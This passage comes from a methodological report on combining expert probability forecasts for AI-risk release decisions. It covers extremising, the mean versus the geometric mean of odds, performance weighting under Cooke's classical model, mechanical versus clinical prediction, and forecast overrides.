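| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

In line with the theory, the median needed less extremising than the mean, and the more expert forecasters, who presumably felt they were missing less information, needed less than the others. The gains are also large, but the researchers chose each power after the outcomes were known and scored it on the same questions, so the table shows the best that extremising could have done. Removing one question at a time barely changed the powers, which suggests that similar powers would suit other questions of that kind.

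A companion study by Satopää and others, also from 2014, averaged the log odds and then extremised the result. Baron and colleagues report that this order seemed to do slightly better on their data. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) offer a rationale in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. They argue that forecasters often differ more because they have different information than because they make random errors.

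Sceptics object to the freedom that extremizing gives the analyst. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a blog post that otherwise supports the practice, warns that the power is one more number for the analyst to choose. Baron and colleagues themselves later found cases in which the best power was below 1, so the average needed to move towards 50%. They presume that those forecasters had been much too extreme.

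### Does it carry over to rare harms?

Baron and colleagues assume that forecasters who lack information move their estimates towards 50%. That is reasonable for a close election. But when the question is about a rare harm, an expert with no specific information about the case should move towards the base rate, which may be far below 1%.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, measure how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the base rate. It rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days, so a forecast of 40% is more extreme than one of 30%, although it is closer to 50%. They reason that every expert's answer already includes the base rate, so an average of several answers counts it several times, and extremising corrects for this repetition.

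The two analysts show how much this matters. When both answer 25%, the odds are 1/3. Squaring them gives 1/9, or 10%, so the usual method would lower the forecast to the base rate just when both checks had flagged the company. The true frequency is 50%. To extremise away from the base rate instead, let B be the odds of the base rate and use

combined odds = B × (O/B)ᵃ

With B = 1/9, O = 1/3 and a = 2, the combined odds are 1, which gives the correct probability of 50%. If the base rate is 50%, B is 1 and the formula reduces to the usual one.

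Here is the same formula applied to the panel's five answers, again with a = 2:

| Assumed base rate | Extremised result | Against a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06% | Release |
| 10% | 0.5% | Release |
| 1% | 5.3% | Hold back |
| 0.1% | 36% | Hold back |

With the same five answers and the same power, the result varies by a factor of more than 600 depending on the base rate, which nobody knows for a new kind of AI harm.

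The power is just as hard to choose. It should be high if the experts hold separate evidence and close to 1 if they all hold the same evidence. If the two analysts had read the results of a single check and both answered 25%, the combined estimate should be 25%. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that when all the experts share information that the decision-maker lacks, it can even be right to pull the average back towards the base rate. An IDEA panel shares its evidence between the rounds, so its second-round answers need less extremising than answers from experts who haven't shared evidence.

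In other fields, analysts settle such questions with data. Lichtendahl and colleagues fitted their formulas to large records of mortgage defaults and defective used cars, where the forecasts came from algorithms. Ranjan and Gneiting proposed another correction, which passes the mean through an adjustable curve, and *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes that the curve's parameters have to come from training data. Weather services have plenty of that data, but a panel on catastrophic cyberattacks has none and should not extremise, because it would be borrowing its exponent from questions about elections.

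The point about random error still applies to rare harms, and it counts against the mean. If the experts are all interpreting the same evidence and their errors are symmetric in log odds, as Baron and colleagues assume, the best estimate from the five answers is 2.3%, and the mean of 10.5% is more than four times too high.

### The dispute over expected loss

Whether to accept that argument depends on what the disagreement between experts represents. Suppose a company can spend $30 million to prevent a $1 billion loss, and one expert puts the risk of that loss at 10% and another at 0.1%. The mean of their estimates is 5.05%, which gives an expected loss of about $50 million, so the company should spend the money. The geometric mean of odds is about 1%, which gives an expected loss of about $10 million, so prevention would cost more than it is worth.

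Defenders of the mean treat the disagreement as uncertainty about which expert is right. If the company thinks each is equally likely to be right, the rules of probability give exactly 5.05%. The experts' own expected losses, $100 million and $1 million, average to the same $50 million. The geometric mean also lets one very confident expert cancel another's 10% warning, which seems reckless. If the second expert answered 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the geometric mean would fall to about 1 in 95,000 and the expected loss to about $10,500.

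Those who prefer the geometric mean object to treating the experts as if exactly one of them were right. Each answer summarises some evidence, and an expert who says 0.1% rather than 1% presumably has a reason. If the other expert says 10%, replacing 0.1% with 1% raises the mean only from 5.05% to 5.5%, but raises the geometric mean from 1.0% to 3.2%. An expert who habitually gives high estimates also has far more influence on the mean than one who habitually gives low ones. However strong the second expert's evidence is, the mean of their two answers can't fall below half of the first expert's answer.

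Similarly, each formula suits a different scoring rule. The mean's Brier score is better than the average of the experts' own scores by the variance of their answers, whether or not the harm happens. The geometric mean of odds also improves on the experts' average score by the same amount in either case, but under the logarithmic score. This score is −ln(q), where q is the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower is better. If a harm occurs, the logarithmic score is 6.9 for a forecast of 0.1% and 9.2 for 0.01%, while both Brier scores are almost exactly 1. So someone who cares about the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 has a reason to prefer the geometric mean. But a formula that scores well over many questions may not lead to a good decision on a single question where the possible loss is very large.

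The case for the mean is stronger when the decision concerns a severe harm. If experts still disagree after discussing the evidence, the cause is probably different views of how AI will change crime rather than random errors, and the company usually can't tell which view is right. The likely result of a wrong estimate is an unnecessary delay if the company used the mean, but the harm itself if it used the geometric mean. A company that considers delay just as bad could reasonably choose a different formula.

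Averaging probabilities is right here because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. Other quantities, such as the average time until the harm occurs, do not. Suppose the 10% and 0.1% are yearly risks. The first expert's answer implies an average wait of 10 years and the second's implies 1,000, so the average of their forecasts is 505 years. Neither combined probability gives that figure, since the mean of 5.05% implies about 20 years and the geometric mean of the odds implies about 96. The organisers should calculate the quantity the company needs from each expert's probability, then average the results.

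The strictness of a threshold also depends on the formula. A limit of 5% on the mean is much stricter than a limit of 5% on the geometric mean, so a company that keeps its threshold but switches from the mean to the geometric mean has relaxed its policy.

### Averaging steps or final answers

In the two-step attack described earlier, averaging the totals gave 13% and averaging the steps gave 9%. With more steps the gap can be much wider. Suppose a harm requires six steps, all of which must occur. Expert A gives each step a 10% chance, assuming that the earlier steps have happened, and Expert B gives each step 99%. A's final answer is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and B's is 0.99⁶, or 94%. The organisers can average these final answers, or average the two experts at each step and then multiply the six averages:

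| Formula | Average the final answers | Average each step, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 47% | 2.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 21% |

With the mean, averaging later gives a result 18 times as high. With the geometric mean, it gives a result about 50 times lower.

The 2.6% comes from averaging the experts' probabilities at each step, which gives 54.5%, and then multiplying the six averages together (0.545⁶). This amounts to flipping a coin at each step to decide whether A or B is right. B is right at every step in only one of the 64 possible sequences. But the experts probably differ for a single reason, such as how capable they expect AI to become, so if B is right about the first step, B is probably right about the rest.

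The step-by-step method also keeps the experts' weights equal, even though the outcome of each step is evidence about whose estimates are better. If the first step happens, B, who gave it 99%, looks much more credible than A, who gave it 10%. Bayes' rule raises B's weight from 50% to 91%, and the average for the second step becomes 91% instead of 54.5%. If the organisers update the weights this way at every step, the six averages multiply to 47%, the same as the mean of the final answers.

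So organisers should normally combine each expert's estimates for the steps into one overall estimate before averaging across experts. Averaging by step makes sense if different specialists answer for different steps. For example, a network engineer may know about break-ins and an insurer about losses, but neither can estimate the whole chain. Averaging by step also makes sense if the organisers have good reason to think that experts' disagreements about different steps are unrelated.

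The mean also depends on the length of the period the experts are asked about. If two experts give constant yearly risks of 10% and 0.1%, their ten-year risks are 65% and 1.0%, with a mean of 33%. Averaging the yearly risks before converting to ten years gives 40%. The organisers should ask about the period the decision covers and average those answers.

### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

When experts estimate a quantity, each gives a probability distribution. The organisers can average the probabilities that the experts give, for each possible value, of the true value being below it. They can also average the quantiles, so that the panel's 90th percentile, for example, is the average of the experts' 90th percentiles.

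Suppose Expert A expects about 100 ransomware attacks and Expert B about 200, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 10. The combined mean is 150 by either method, but the distributions look nothing alike:

| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Two humps, at 100 and 200 | One hump, at 150 |
| Standard deviation | 51 | 10 |
| 95th percentile | 213 | 166 |
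| Chance of more than 190 attacks | 42% | 0.003% |

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl et al., 2013) compares the methods. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) summarises the finding that averaging quantiles gives a sharper distribution and, if the experts' distributions share a shape, keeps that shape. This is attractive when experts broadly agree and a plain average would be too wide. In this example, though, it gives a confident forecast of 150, which A and B both consider nearly impossible.

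*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes an intermediate method, which removes the distributions with the lowest and highest means and averages the probabilities of the rest. This narrows the result and improves its calibration when the experts are diverse. The objection to trimming still applies to a panel on severe harms, because the discarded expert with the highest mean may be the only one who gave the worst outcomes much weight.

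Averaging probabilities, as SaferAI's equal-weight mixture does, keeps each expert's worst case in the result. Organisers can average quantiles without meaning to, by taking the mean of everyone's lower limits and the mean of everyone's upper limits and presenting the two as the panel's range. That range may look precise only because it leaves out the disagreement between experts.

### Matching the formula to the purpose

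For the System X question, these considerations favour the mean of the experts' final answers, with no trimming and no extremising. Other purposes call for other formulas:

| Purpose | Suitable formula | What the rule must also state |
|---|---|---|
| Compare an expected loss with the cost of preventing it | Mean of the final answers | The threshold, set with the mean in view |
| Add up risks from separate, mutually exclusive events | Mean | How the events divide the total |
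| Limit the influence of any one expert | Median | What to do with an even number of answers |
| Score well over many questions when the experts' errors are mostly noise | Geometric mean of odds | The floor for answers of zero |
| Combine separate evidence on questions with a long record of outcomes | Extremised geometric mean of odds | The power, the base rate and the data behind both |
| Estimate a harm that needs several steps | Multiply each expert's steps, then take the mean | Which experts must answer every step |
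| Show the full range of possible damage | Average of probabilities | How to fit a curve to each expert's answers |
| Describe a typical forecast when experts broadly agree | Average of quantiles | Which quantiles to average |

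## Equal weights or weights based on past accuracy

The formulas compared so far give every expert the same weight, but a company might reasonably want to give some experts more weight than others. Seniority and reputation are poor guides to who estimates well, so the company can instead test the experts on questions with known answers and weight them by their scores. The best-studied method for setting these performance weights is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues introduced in the late 1980s. Its name comes from an analogy with classical hypothesis testing.

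### How the classical model sets the weights

The organisers mix seed questions with the questions they need answered. Seed questions come from the same field, and the organisers know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. Every question is about a quantity, such as the number of ransomware claims an insurer received last quarter, and the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for it. These percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

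The organisers then count how often the true values fell into each interval. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formula for comparing the two sets of figures. If N is the number of seed questions, pᵢ the probability the expert gave to interval i, and sᵢ the share of true values that fell there, the organisers calculate

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

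The result is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. A chi-square table with three degrees of freedom converts the result into the calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that luck alone would rarely produce so large a mismatch.

An expert could score well on calibration with very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organisers find the smallest range that covers every expert's answers and the true value, and extend it slightly at both ends. If wᵢ is the fraction of that range that lies in interval i, the information score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/wᵢ), averaged over the questions. (For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, they measure the range on a logarithmic scale.)

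An expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets zero weight. Every other expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. To choose the cut-off, the organisers try each possible value, combine the remaining experts' distributions, and score the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. They keep the cut-off that gives the combination the highest product of the two scores.

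Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert's percentiles fall at the same points along the range every time:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.0018 |
| Percentiles, as % of the way along the range | 30, 50, 70 | 35, 50, 65 | 45, 50, 55 |
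| Information score | 0.55 | 0.79 | 1.76 |
| Product of the scores | 0.376 | 0.249 | 0.003 |
| Weight with no cut-off | 59.9% | 39.6% | 0.5% |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 60% | 40% | 0 |

C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them. C's information score is three times A's, but C's calibration score is nearly 400 times lower, so C gets far less weight than A. The information score mainly affects the relative weights of experts who are about equally well calibrated.

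If the three experts then put the risk from System X at 1%, 4% and 20%, the equal-weight average is 8.3%. With weights of 60%, 40% and zero, it is 2.2%. With a 5% threshold, the company would hold the system back under equal weights but release it under the unequal ones.

A cut-off above 0.31 would leave A as the only expert with any weight. This often happens in practice. Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 panels in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, and in 12 of them the best-scoring combination consisted only of the best expert's answers. A company that recruits nine people to get a range of views may therefore end up using only one person's estimates.

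Ten seed questions may also be too few to rank experts reliably. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) compares a perfectly calibrated expert with a badly overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert has a 24% chance of getting the higher calibration score on five questions, and still has a 14% chance on ten. More questions don't always produce stable weights. In one study with 23 seed questions, an expert had a weight of 77%, but removing a single question could change it to between 41% and 100%, depending on the question.

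### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Performance weights will look more accurate than they are if they are tested on the same seed questions used to set them. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) instead removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights on 9 of 14 panels. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still win on at least 9 panels about 21% of the time by chance.

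Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue that Clemen had raised, but he later argued that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Each removal shifts weight towards whoever was wrong about the removed question. For example, if one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, they deserve equal weight after equal numbers of heads and tails. If one tail is then removed from the record, the first expert looks four times as credible, and the weighted forecast for the removed toss is 68% heads, although it landed tails.

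The bias is real, though real panels rarely disagree so symmetrically. It should also affect any test that holds back some of the seed questions, at least a little, so it can't explain why performance weights did better in the larger studies:

| Study | Panels | Method | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | Remove one question at a time | 9 of 14 panels |
| Cooke, in his 2008 reply | 13 | Use each half of the questions to predict the other | 20 of 26 comparisons |
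| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | 62 | Try every possible split | 45 of 62 panels |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | Set weights on 80% of the questions, test on the rest | 26 of 33 panels |

The largest of these is *The effect of the number of seed variables* (Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2014). Performance weights typically scored more than twice as high as equal weights. Cooke puts the average ratio at 2.46, and his later paper with Colson puts it at 2.25. Both figures use the classical model's own measure, calibration times information, which its weights are designed to raise. On a more neutral test, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of about 75 million predictions. Those predictions come from overlapping splits of the same 62 sets of answers, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

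Colson and Cooke analysed 33 newer, more uniform panels, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. The average ratio was 3.36 when the same questions set and tested the weights, and 1.44 when the researchers held back a fifth of the questions for testing. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of 26 wins in 33 would be about 0.001. Cooke has a stake in the method, but the paper uses Eggstaff's code and reports the results that go against him.

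On new questions, performance weights had about three-quarters of the calibration score of equal weights. Their overall score was still higher because their information score was about twice as high (2 × 0.75 = 1.5, close to the ratio of 1.44). They gave narrower ranges that were somewhat less trustworthy. That may be a good trade-off for someone estimating the cost of an invasive fish, but a company worried about the worst outcomes has less reason to accept it.

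The advantage also varied widely from panel to panel. On a panel about errors by flight crews, performance weights scored about seven times as high as equal weights, while on one about surgical procedures they scored less than half as high. Neither the number of experts nor the number of seed questions predicted which panels would benefit. The best predictor was the calibration of the best expert, which makes sense, because weights can't help much if nobody on the panel is well calibrated. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts on these 33 panels were statistically accurate.

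"Equal weights" in these comparisons means averaging probabilities. Averaging quantiles did much worse. In 18 of the 33 panels, the ranges it produced missed the truth so often that a standard test would reject them as miscalibrated.

### Why simple averages do well in economics

Economists have long records of forecasts and outcomes, so they can calculate which weights would have worked best in the past. Yet these weights often do no better than a simple average on new data, a problem economists call the forecast combination puzzle. In *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Smith and Wallis (2009) attribute it to errors in estimating the weights, and support this explanation with simulations and a reanalysis of an earlier study.

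Two forecasters are enough to show how this works. Suppose their errors are independent and average out to zero, with a variance of 1 for forecaster A and 1.5 for forecaster B. If A's weight is w, the variance of the combined error is

w² + 1.5(1 − w)²

The variance of the weighted average is lowest, at 0.600, when A has a weight of 60%. Equal weights give 0.625, so knowing exactly how good each forecaster is would reduce the variance by only 4%.

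The organisers don't know, and have to estimate the two variances from past errors. On a record of ten questions with bell-shaped errors, there is a 27% chance that B will look like the better forecaster. Suppose their average squared errors come out as 1.4 for A and 1.0 for B. The organisers would give A a weight of 42%, and the variance would rise to 0.684, which is worse than if they had never looked at the record. Averaged over all the records they might have seen, the results are:

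| Questions in the record | Variance with estimated weights | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.700 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.654 | 0.625 |
| 23 | 0.624 | 0.625 |
| 100 | 0.606 | 0.625 |

The estimated weights take 23 questions to catch up with equal weights, and even after 100 the gain is tiny. More forecasters mean more weights to estimate, and so more ways to get them wrong. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, add that estimated weights can bias the combined forecast even if the individual forecasts are unbiased.

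*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier et al., 2023) argues instead that the usual way of producing combinations makes the statistical tests too weak to detect real differences, which favours the simple average. If this is right, the economic record supports equal weights less than it seems to.

The economists' results and Cooke's are compatible because performance weights work better when experts differ greatly in skill, while equal weights are safer when they are about equally good. If B's error variance were 4 instead of 1.5, weights estimated from ten questions would give an average variance of 0.86, compared with 1.25 for equal weights. Professional economic forecasters read the same statistics and use similar models. The scientists and engineers on Cooke's panels were answering unfamiliar questions about their own uncertainty, and some were far better at it than others.

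AI experts may well differ in accuracy as much as Cooke's experts did. But weighting them by past accuracy only helps if accuracy on the seed questions predicts accuracy on the question the company cares about.

### What could serve as seed questions for AI risk

For the System X question, the organisers could ask how many newly exploited software flaws a public catalogue will list next quarter, or how much an insurer paid out for ransomware last quarter, if the insurer has not yet published the figure. They could also ask what share of a set of hacking puzzles an unreleased model solved, though this question is fair only for outside experts, because the company's staff may have seen the results. The answers to all of these would be available within months, and a panel could assemble ten such questions.

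The seed questions are a useful test of whether experts know about cybercrime and give wide enough ranges. An expert whose ranges keep missing the truth on ransomware payments is probably overconfident about other matters too. It is much less clear that the expert who does best on them would be the best judge of a rare catastrophe. The questions concern attacks that happen every week, with tools that criminals already have. The experts disagree mainly about how far a new system will change that, and someone who knows last year's figures perfectly can still be wrong about it.

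The cross-validation studies test whether experts' performance on some seed questions predicts their performance on others, because, as Colson and Cooke acknowledge, panels rarely learn the answers to the questions they were convened for. Even the favourable results therefore show only that skill carries over from one seed question to another within a field. They leave open whether it carries over to the panel's actual questions.

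Testing experts directly on unlikely events would take far too many questions to tell forecasters apart, as described earlier for the Brier score. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance when the true figure is 3%. There is still a 19% chance that no more than one of them happens, and one is the number to expect if 1% were correct.

Hanea and colleagues point out that scoring experts reliably on event probabilities takes many more seed questions than scoring them on quantities, and that all the evidence for performance weights comes from quantities. Long records of event forecasts do exist. The Good Judgment Project, which won a large forecasting tournament on world events, chose its superforecasters by their past scores and in effect gave the other 98% of participants no weight. But it had far more questions than an AI risk panel will have, and few of them were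 about anything as unlikely as a billion-dollar cyberattack. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is more comparable to an AI risk panel, because the same people answered both near-term questions and questions about human extinction.

Equal weights are the better default for a single probability of a rare harm. Performance weights make more sense for the quantities in a larger risk model, such as the number of attacks a criminal group attempts in a year, because there are good seed questions about them.

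### Substitutes for a track record

Organisers who can't test the experts might still weight them by signs of good judgement. Hanea and colleagues compared 21 ways of combining probabilities, most of them weighted averages of this kind. Some gave more weight to people who listed more distinct reasons, changed their estimates more after discussion, wrote longer comments, or scored better on a quiz about statistics and research methods. Others favoured people who gave narrower ranges or avoided round numbers.

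The researchers had three sets of forecasts with known outcomes. In one, 25 people used the IDEA protocol to judge whether 25 findings in social and behavioural science had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. The other two came from the tournament on world events and covered 155 and 304 questions. The largest set contained only probabilities, so they could not calculate most of the weights for it. Only the set of 25 findings included enough information to try every method.

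The methods scored similarly. The best and worst Brier scores differed by 0.04 on the 25 findings and by 0.02 or less on the other two sets. Weighting by reasons did poorly on the Brier score, possibly because people gave their reasons aloud at the workshop instead of typing them. Weighting by willingness to revise ranked first on one measure of accuracy but among the worst on the others. The plain average ranked near the bottom fairly consistently, which gives the substitutes some support, but Hanea and colleagues say that the differences are not significant and that it is "not clear" whether such weights are worthwhile.

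The most promising substitute was the width of an expert's range. Four of the five methods with the best Brier scores on the 25 findings used it in some form. On a question about a rare harm, though, organisers who used it meaning to reward precision would end up rewarding low estimates. An expert who answers 0.1% will usually give a range of a fraction of a percentage point, while one who answers 40% may give a range of 60 points, because there is more room. Suppose each of the five experts in the earlier example gives a range from half their best guess to twice it. If the organisers weight them in inverse proportion to the width of that range, the average falls from 10.5% to 0.4%. These data could not have revealed the problem, because about half of the 25 findings held up and roughly a fifth to a quarter of the world events happened.

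Weights based on behaviour are also easy to game. An expert who knows that revising an estimate increases their weight can start with an extreme answer and then move to the one they believed all along. Quiz scores are harder to fake, but a statistics quiz gives little evidence of what an expert knows about ransomware.

### Fixing unequal weights in advance

Performance weights require no discretion. The organisers can choose the seed questions, the scoring formula and the method for setting the cut-off before any expert answers. They won't know the weights in advance, but those choices will fully determine them once the experts have answered. Equal weighting does not guarantee commitment to a fixed rule, because an analyst who had calculated both 8.3% and 2.2% for the three experts could still choose between them.

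Performance weights do require more choices than equal weights, and each choice is an opportunity to influence the result. Someone who knows that C is weak on insurance data can reduce C's influence by adding seed questions about insurance. The organisers should settle the seed questions before they know who is on the panel, or have an outsider write them, and calculate the weights before opening the answers to the real question.

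Organisers can also use the seed questions to choose between the two methods. Colson and Cooke suggest that a panel might use equal weights if performance weights do better than equal weights on the questions used to set them but not on questions held back. The organisers can write that test into the rule, including the share of questions to hold back. Because the test uses only the seed answers, the experts' estimates of the harm cannot affect the choice of weights.

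## Whether fixing the rule in advance improves accuracy and calibration

A company that commits in advance to the mean of its panel's answers is averaging, using a formula instead of a committee's judgement, and choosing that formula early. Any of these might improve the forecast. The evidence for averaging comes from arithmetic, the evidence for using a formula from psychology, and the evidence for choosing it early from epidemic forecasting.

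### What averaging guarantees

Averaging has the firmest support because part of the case for it needs no data. Let pᵢ be each expert's probability, m the mean of those probabilities, and y the outcome (1 or 0). Each expert's error has two parts:

pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Square both sides and average over the experts. The cross term disappears, because the experts' deviations from their own mean add up to zero. What remains is the variance of the estimates plus the squared error of the mean, so

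Brier score of the mean = average of the members' Brier scores − variance of the estimates

For the panel that answered 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%:

| | Average member's score | Variance of the estimates | Score of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm does not happen | 0.034 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Harm happens | 0.824 | 0.023 | 0.801 |

The median is not guaranteed to score better than the average member. A median of 2% scores 0.0004 if the harm does not happen, far better than the mean, but 0.960 if it does, worse than the average member.

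The guarantee only compares the mean with the average member's score, which is what a company would expect if it picked one of the five experts at random. If the harm does not happen, four of the five experts score better than the mean, including the one who answered 10% (0.010 against 0.011). A company that would otherwise have asked its best specialist needs to compare the mean with that specialist. When the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the mean of five has an error variance 40% below a typical member's, so a specialist's would have to be that low to do as well. Some specialists are probably that good, but the company would have to know which ones.

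Averaging also does not remove a bias that the experts share. Suppose the true probability is 10%, and five experts who have read the same reassuring test report answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 3%. Their mean is 2%. The experts' expected Brier scores average 0.0965, and the expected score of their mean forecast is 0.0964. A forecaster who knew the true probability would have an expected score of 0.09.

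Averaging tends to improve calibration when the experts are overconfident, but it tends to make the combined estimate underconfident when they are well calibrated. The decomposition also gives no reason to fix the rule in advance, because it holds no matter when the analyst chooses the mean.

### Formulas against judgement in medicine and hiring

Psychologists have compared formulas with human judgement since at least the 1940s. They call a method of combining evidence "mechanical" if it applies the same formula to every case, and "clinical" or "holistic" if a person or committee weighs the evidence afresh each time. A panel's chair who reads the estimates and then settles on a number is using the clinical method.

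*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared experts' predictions with predictions made by a formula. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many of the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

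Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, asked the same question about choosing employees and students. They found 25 samples in 17 studies. With one partial exception, the human judges had seen at least as much information as the formula used, and often more. The researchers measured how strongly each kind of prediction correlated with what happened later, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

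| What the studies predicted | Formula | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The last row is nearly a tie, and its figure for judgement rests on only 161 students. Many of the formulas also had an advantage that a panel's mean would not have, because researchers had fitted their weights to data, and a fitted formula predicts better for the people used to fit it than for new ones. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formulas only tied with judgement on two of the five outcomes.

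The most useful comparisons for a risk panel are therefore those in which the researchers gave every score the same weight instead of fitting the weights. Eight of the 25 samples used equal weights, and the formula predicted better than the judges in all eight. One came from a 1988 study by Feltham of 141 people who had taken part in assessment exercises. An equally weighted total of the exercise scores had a correlation of 0.28 with job performance. The assessors' judgment of the same people, reached through group discussion, had a correlation of only 0.16, even though they also had the results of a cognitive test that was not included in the formula.

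Judgement sometimes predicts better than a formula. In a 1964 study of 38 students, faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the students' achievement, compared with 0.54 for the formula. The faculty may have noticed things that test scores don't capture, but with so few students, the difference could also be luck.

The usual reason for the formulas' success is that people are inconsistent. A judge may count past achievements heavily for one candidate and lightly for the next, for no good reason. Researchers have shown this by fitting a formula to a judge's past decisions and using it to predict new cases. In the work that Kuncel and colleagues review, the formula consistently predicts more accurately than the judge. The judge's departures from their usual practice must be mostly noise, since removing them improves the predictions. A chair who dismisses a 40% answer as alarmist in one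 meeting and takes a similar answer seriously in the next may have a reason each time, but these studies suggest that such reasons are, on average, less useful than they seem.

It is harder to say how much of this applies to a panel on AI risk. Recruiters and admissions officers handle many similar cases and eventually learn how people performed, while a panel may face a question with no precedent. The formulas combined test scores and ratings, not experts' probabilities. Most outcomes were also matters of degree rather than rare events.

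Kuncel's results are correlations, which show whether higher predictions go with higher outcomes but not whether the predictions are the right size. If a chair halved every probability that a panel produced, the correlation with outcomes would not change, although the forecasts might now be badly calibrated. The results therefore support using formulas to rank cases, but they don't show whether formulas improve calibration, which matters more to a company comparing one number with a 5% threshold. Even so, the chairs of risk panels are probably inconsistent, as people generally are.

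### When managers overrule a forecast

Sales forecasting at supply-chain companies is a closer parallel to an override. A computer forecasts next month's sales from past sales, and a planner may then change the figure. The review *Forecasting* (2020) calls these adjustments the most common form of judgemental forecasting in practice.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the four, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales. An earlier article for practitioners, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*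 (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), described the amount of adjustment at the four companies as excessive.

Managers' judgment also had some value in other field studies. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises work by Blattberg and Hoch, who studied forecasts in five companies in 1990. Managers' forecasts explained on average 25% of the variation that the statistical models had missed, and combining the two improved accuracy. At a British healthcare company, managers' adjustments improved accuracy overall despite an optimistic bias, and managers were good at identifying the statistical forecasts that most needed revision.

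Many of the practitioners interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) were more pessimistic, saying that overriding a forecast usually does more harm than good, partly because managers mistake random variation for a signal. Their impressions are weaker evidence than the 60,000 forecasts, but the two are consistent if most adjustments are small responses to noise and a minority are large responses to real news.

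A planner's main advantage is having information that the formula leaves out, such as next month's promotion when the forecast is based only on past sales. A panel's mean already reflects what all its experts know, so the chair has less to add. But the chair may know better than the panel whether the answers mean what they appear to mean. If an expert has typed 60 for 0.6, or answered a question about a different harm, the correction is likely to be both large and right. Nudging 5.3% down to 4.8% because the lower figure "feels closer" is the kind of small adjustment that made the sales forecasts worse.

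Planners overestimated sales because they hoped sales would be high. A company that hopes to release its AI system would underestimate its risk, so an override that lowers the risk estimate deserves more suspicion than one that raises it.

Blattberg and Hoch's result also suggests how to use a chair's knowledge without giving the chair discretion. The chair can submit an estimate privately, before seeing the others, and the rule can count it as a sixth answer with the same weight as the rest. If the chair estimates the risk at 1%, the mean falls from 10.5% to 8.9%.

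### Choosing the formula before the outcomes

Epidemiologists have run large tests of rules fixed in advance, because they have many competing models and find out within weeks which were right. Since the 2013/2014 season, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a public contest to forecast seasonal influenza. Four of the teams formed the FluSight Network and combined 21 of their models into an "ensemble", a weighted average of the models' probability distributions. They based the weights on the models' performance in seven past seasons and fixed them before the 2017/2018 season began.

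That season was one of the most severe in 15 years, which made it a hard test. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.* (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) reports that the ensemble did better on average than each of its 21 components and came second in the whole contest. It also beat the CDC's own ensemble, a simple average of all the models entered.

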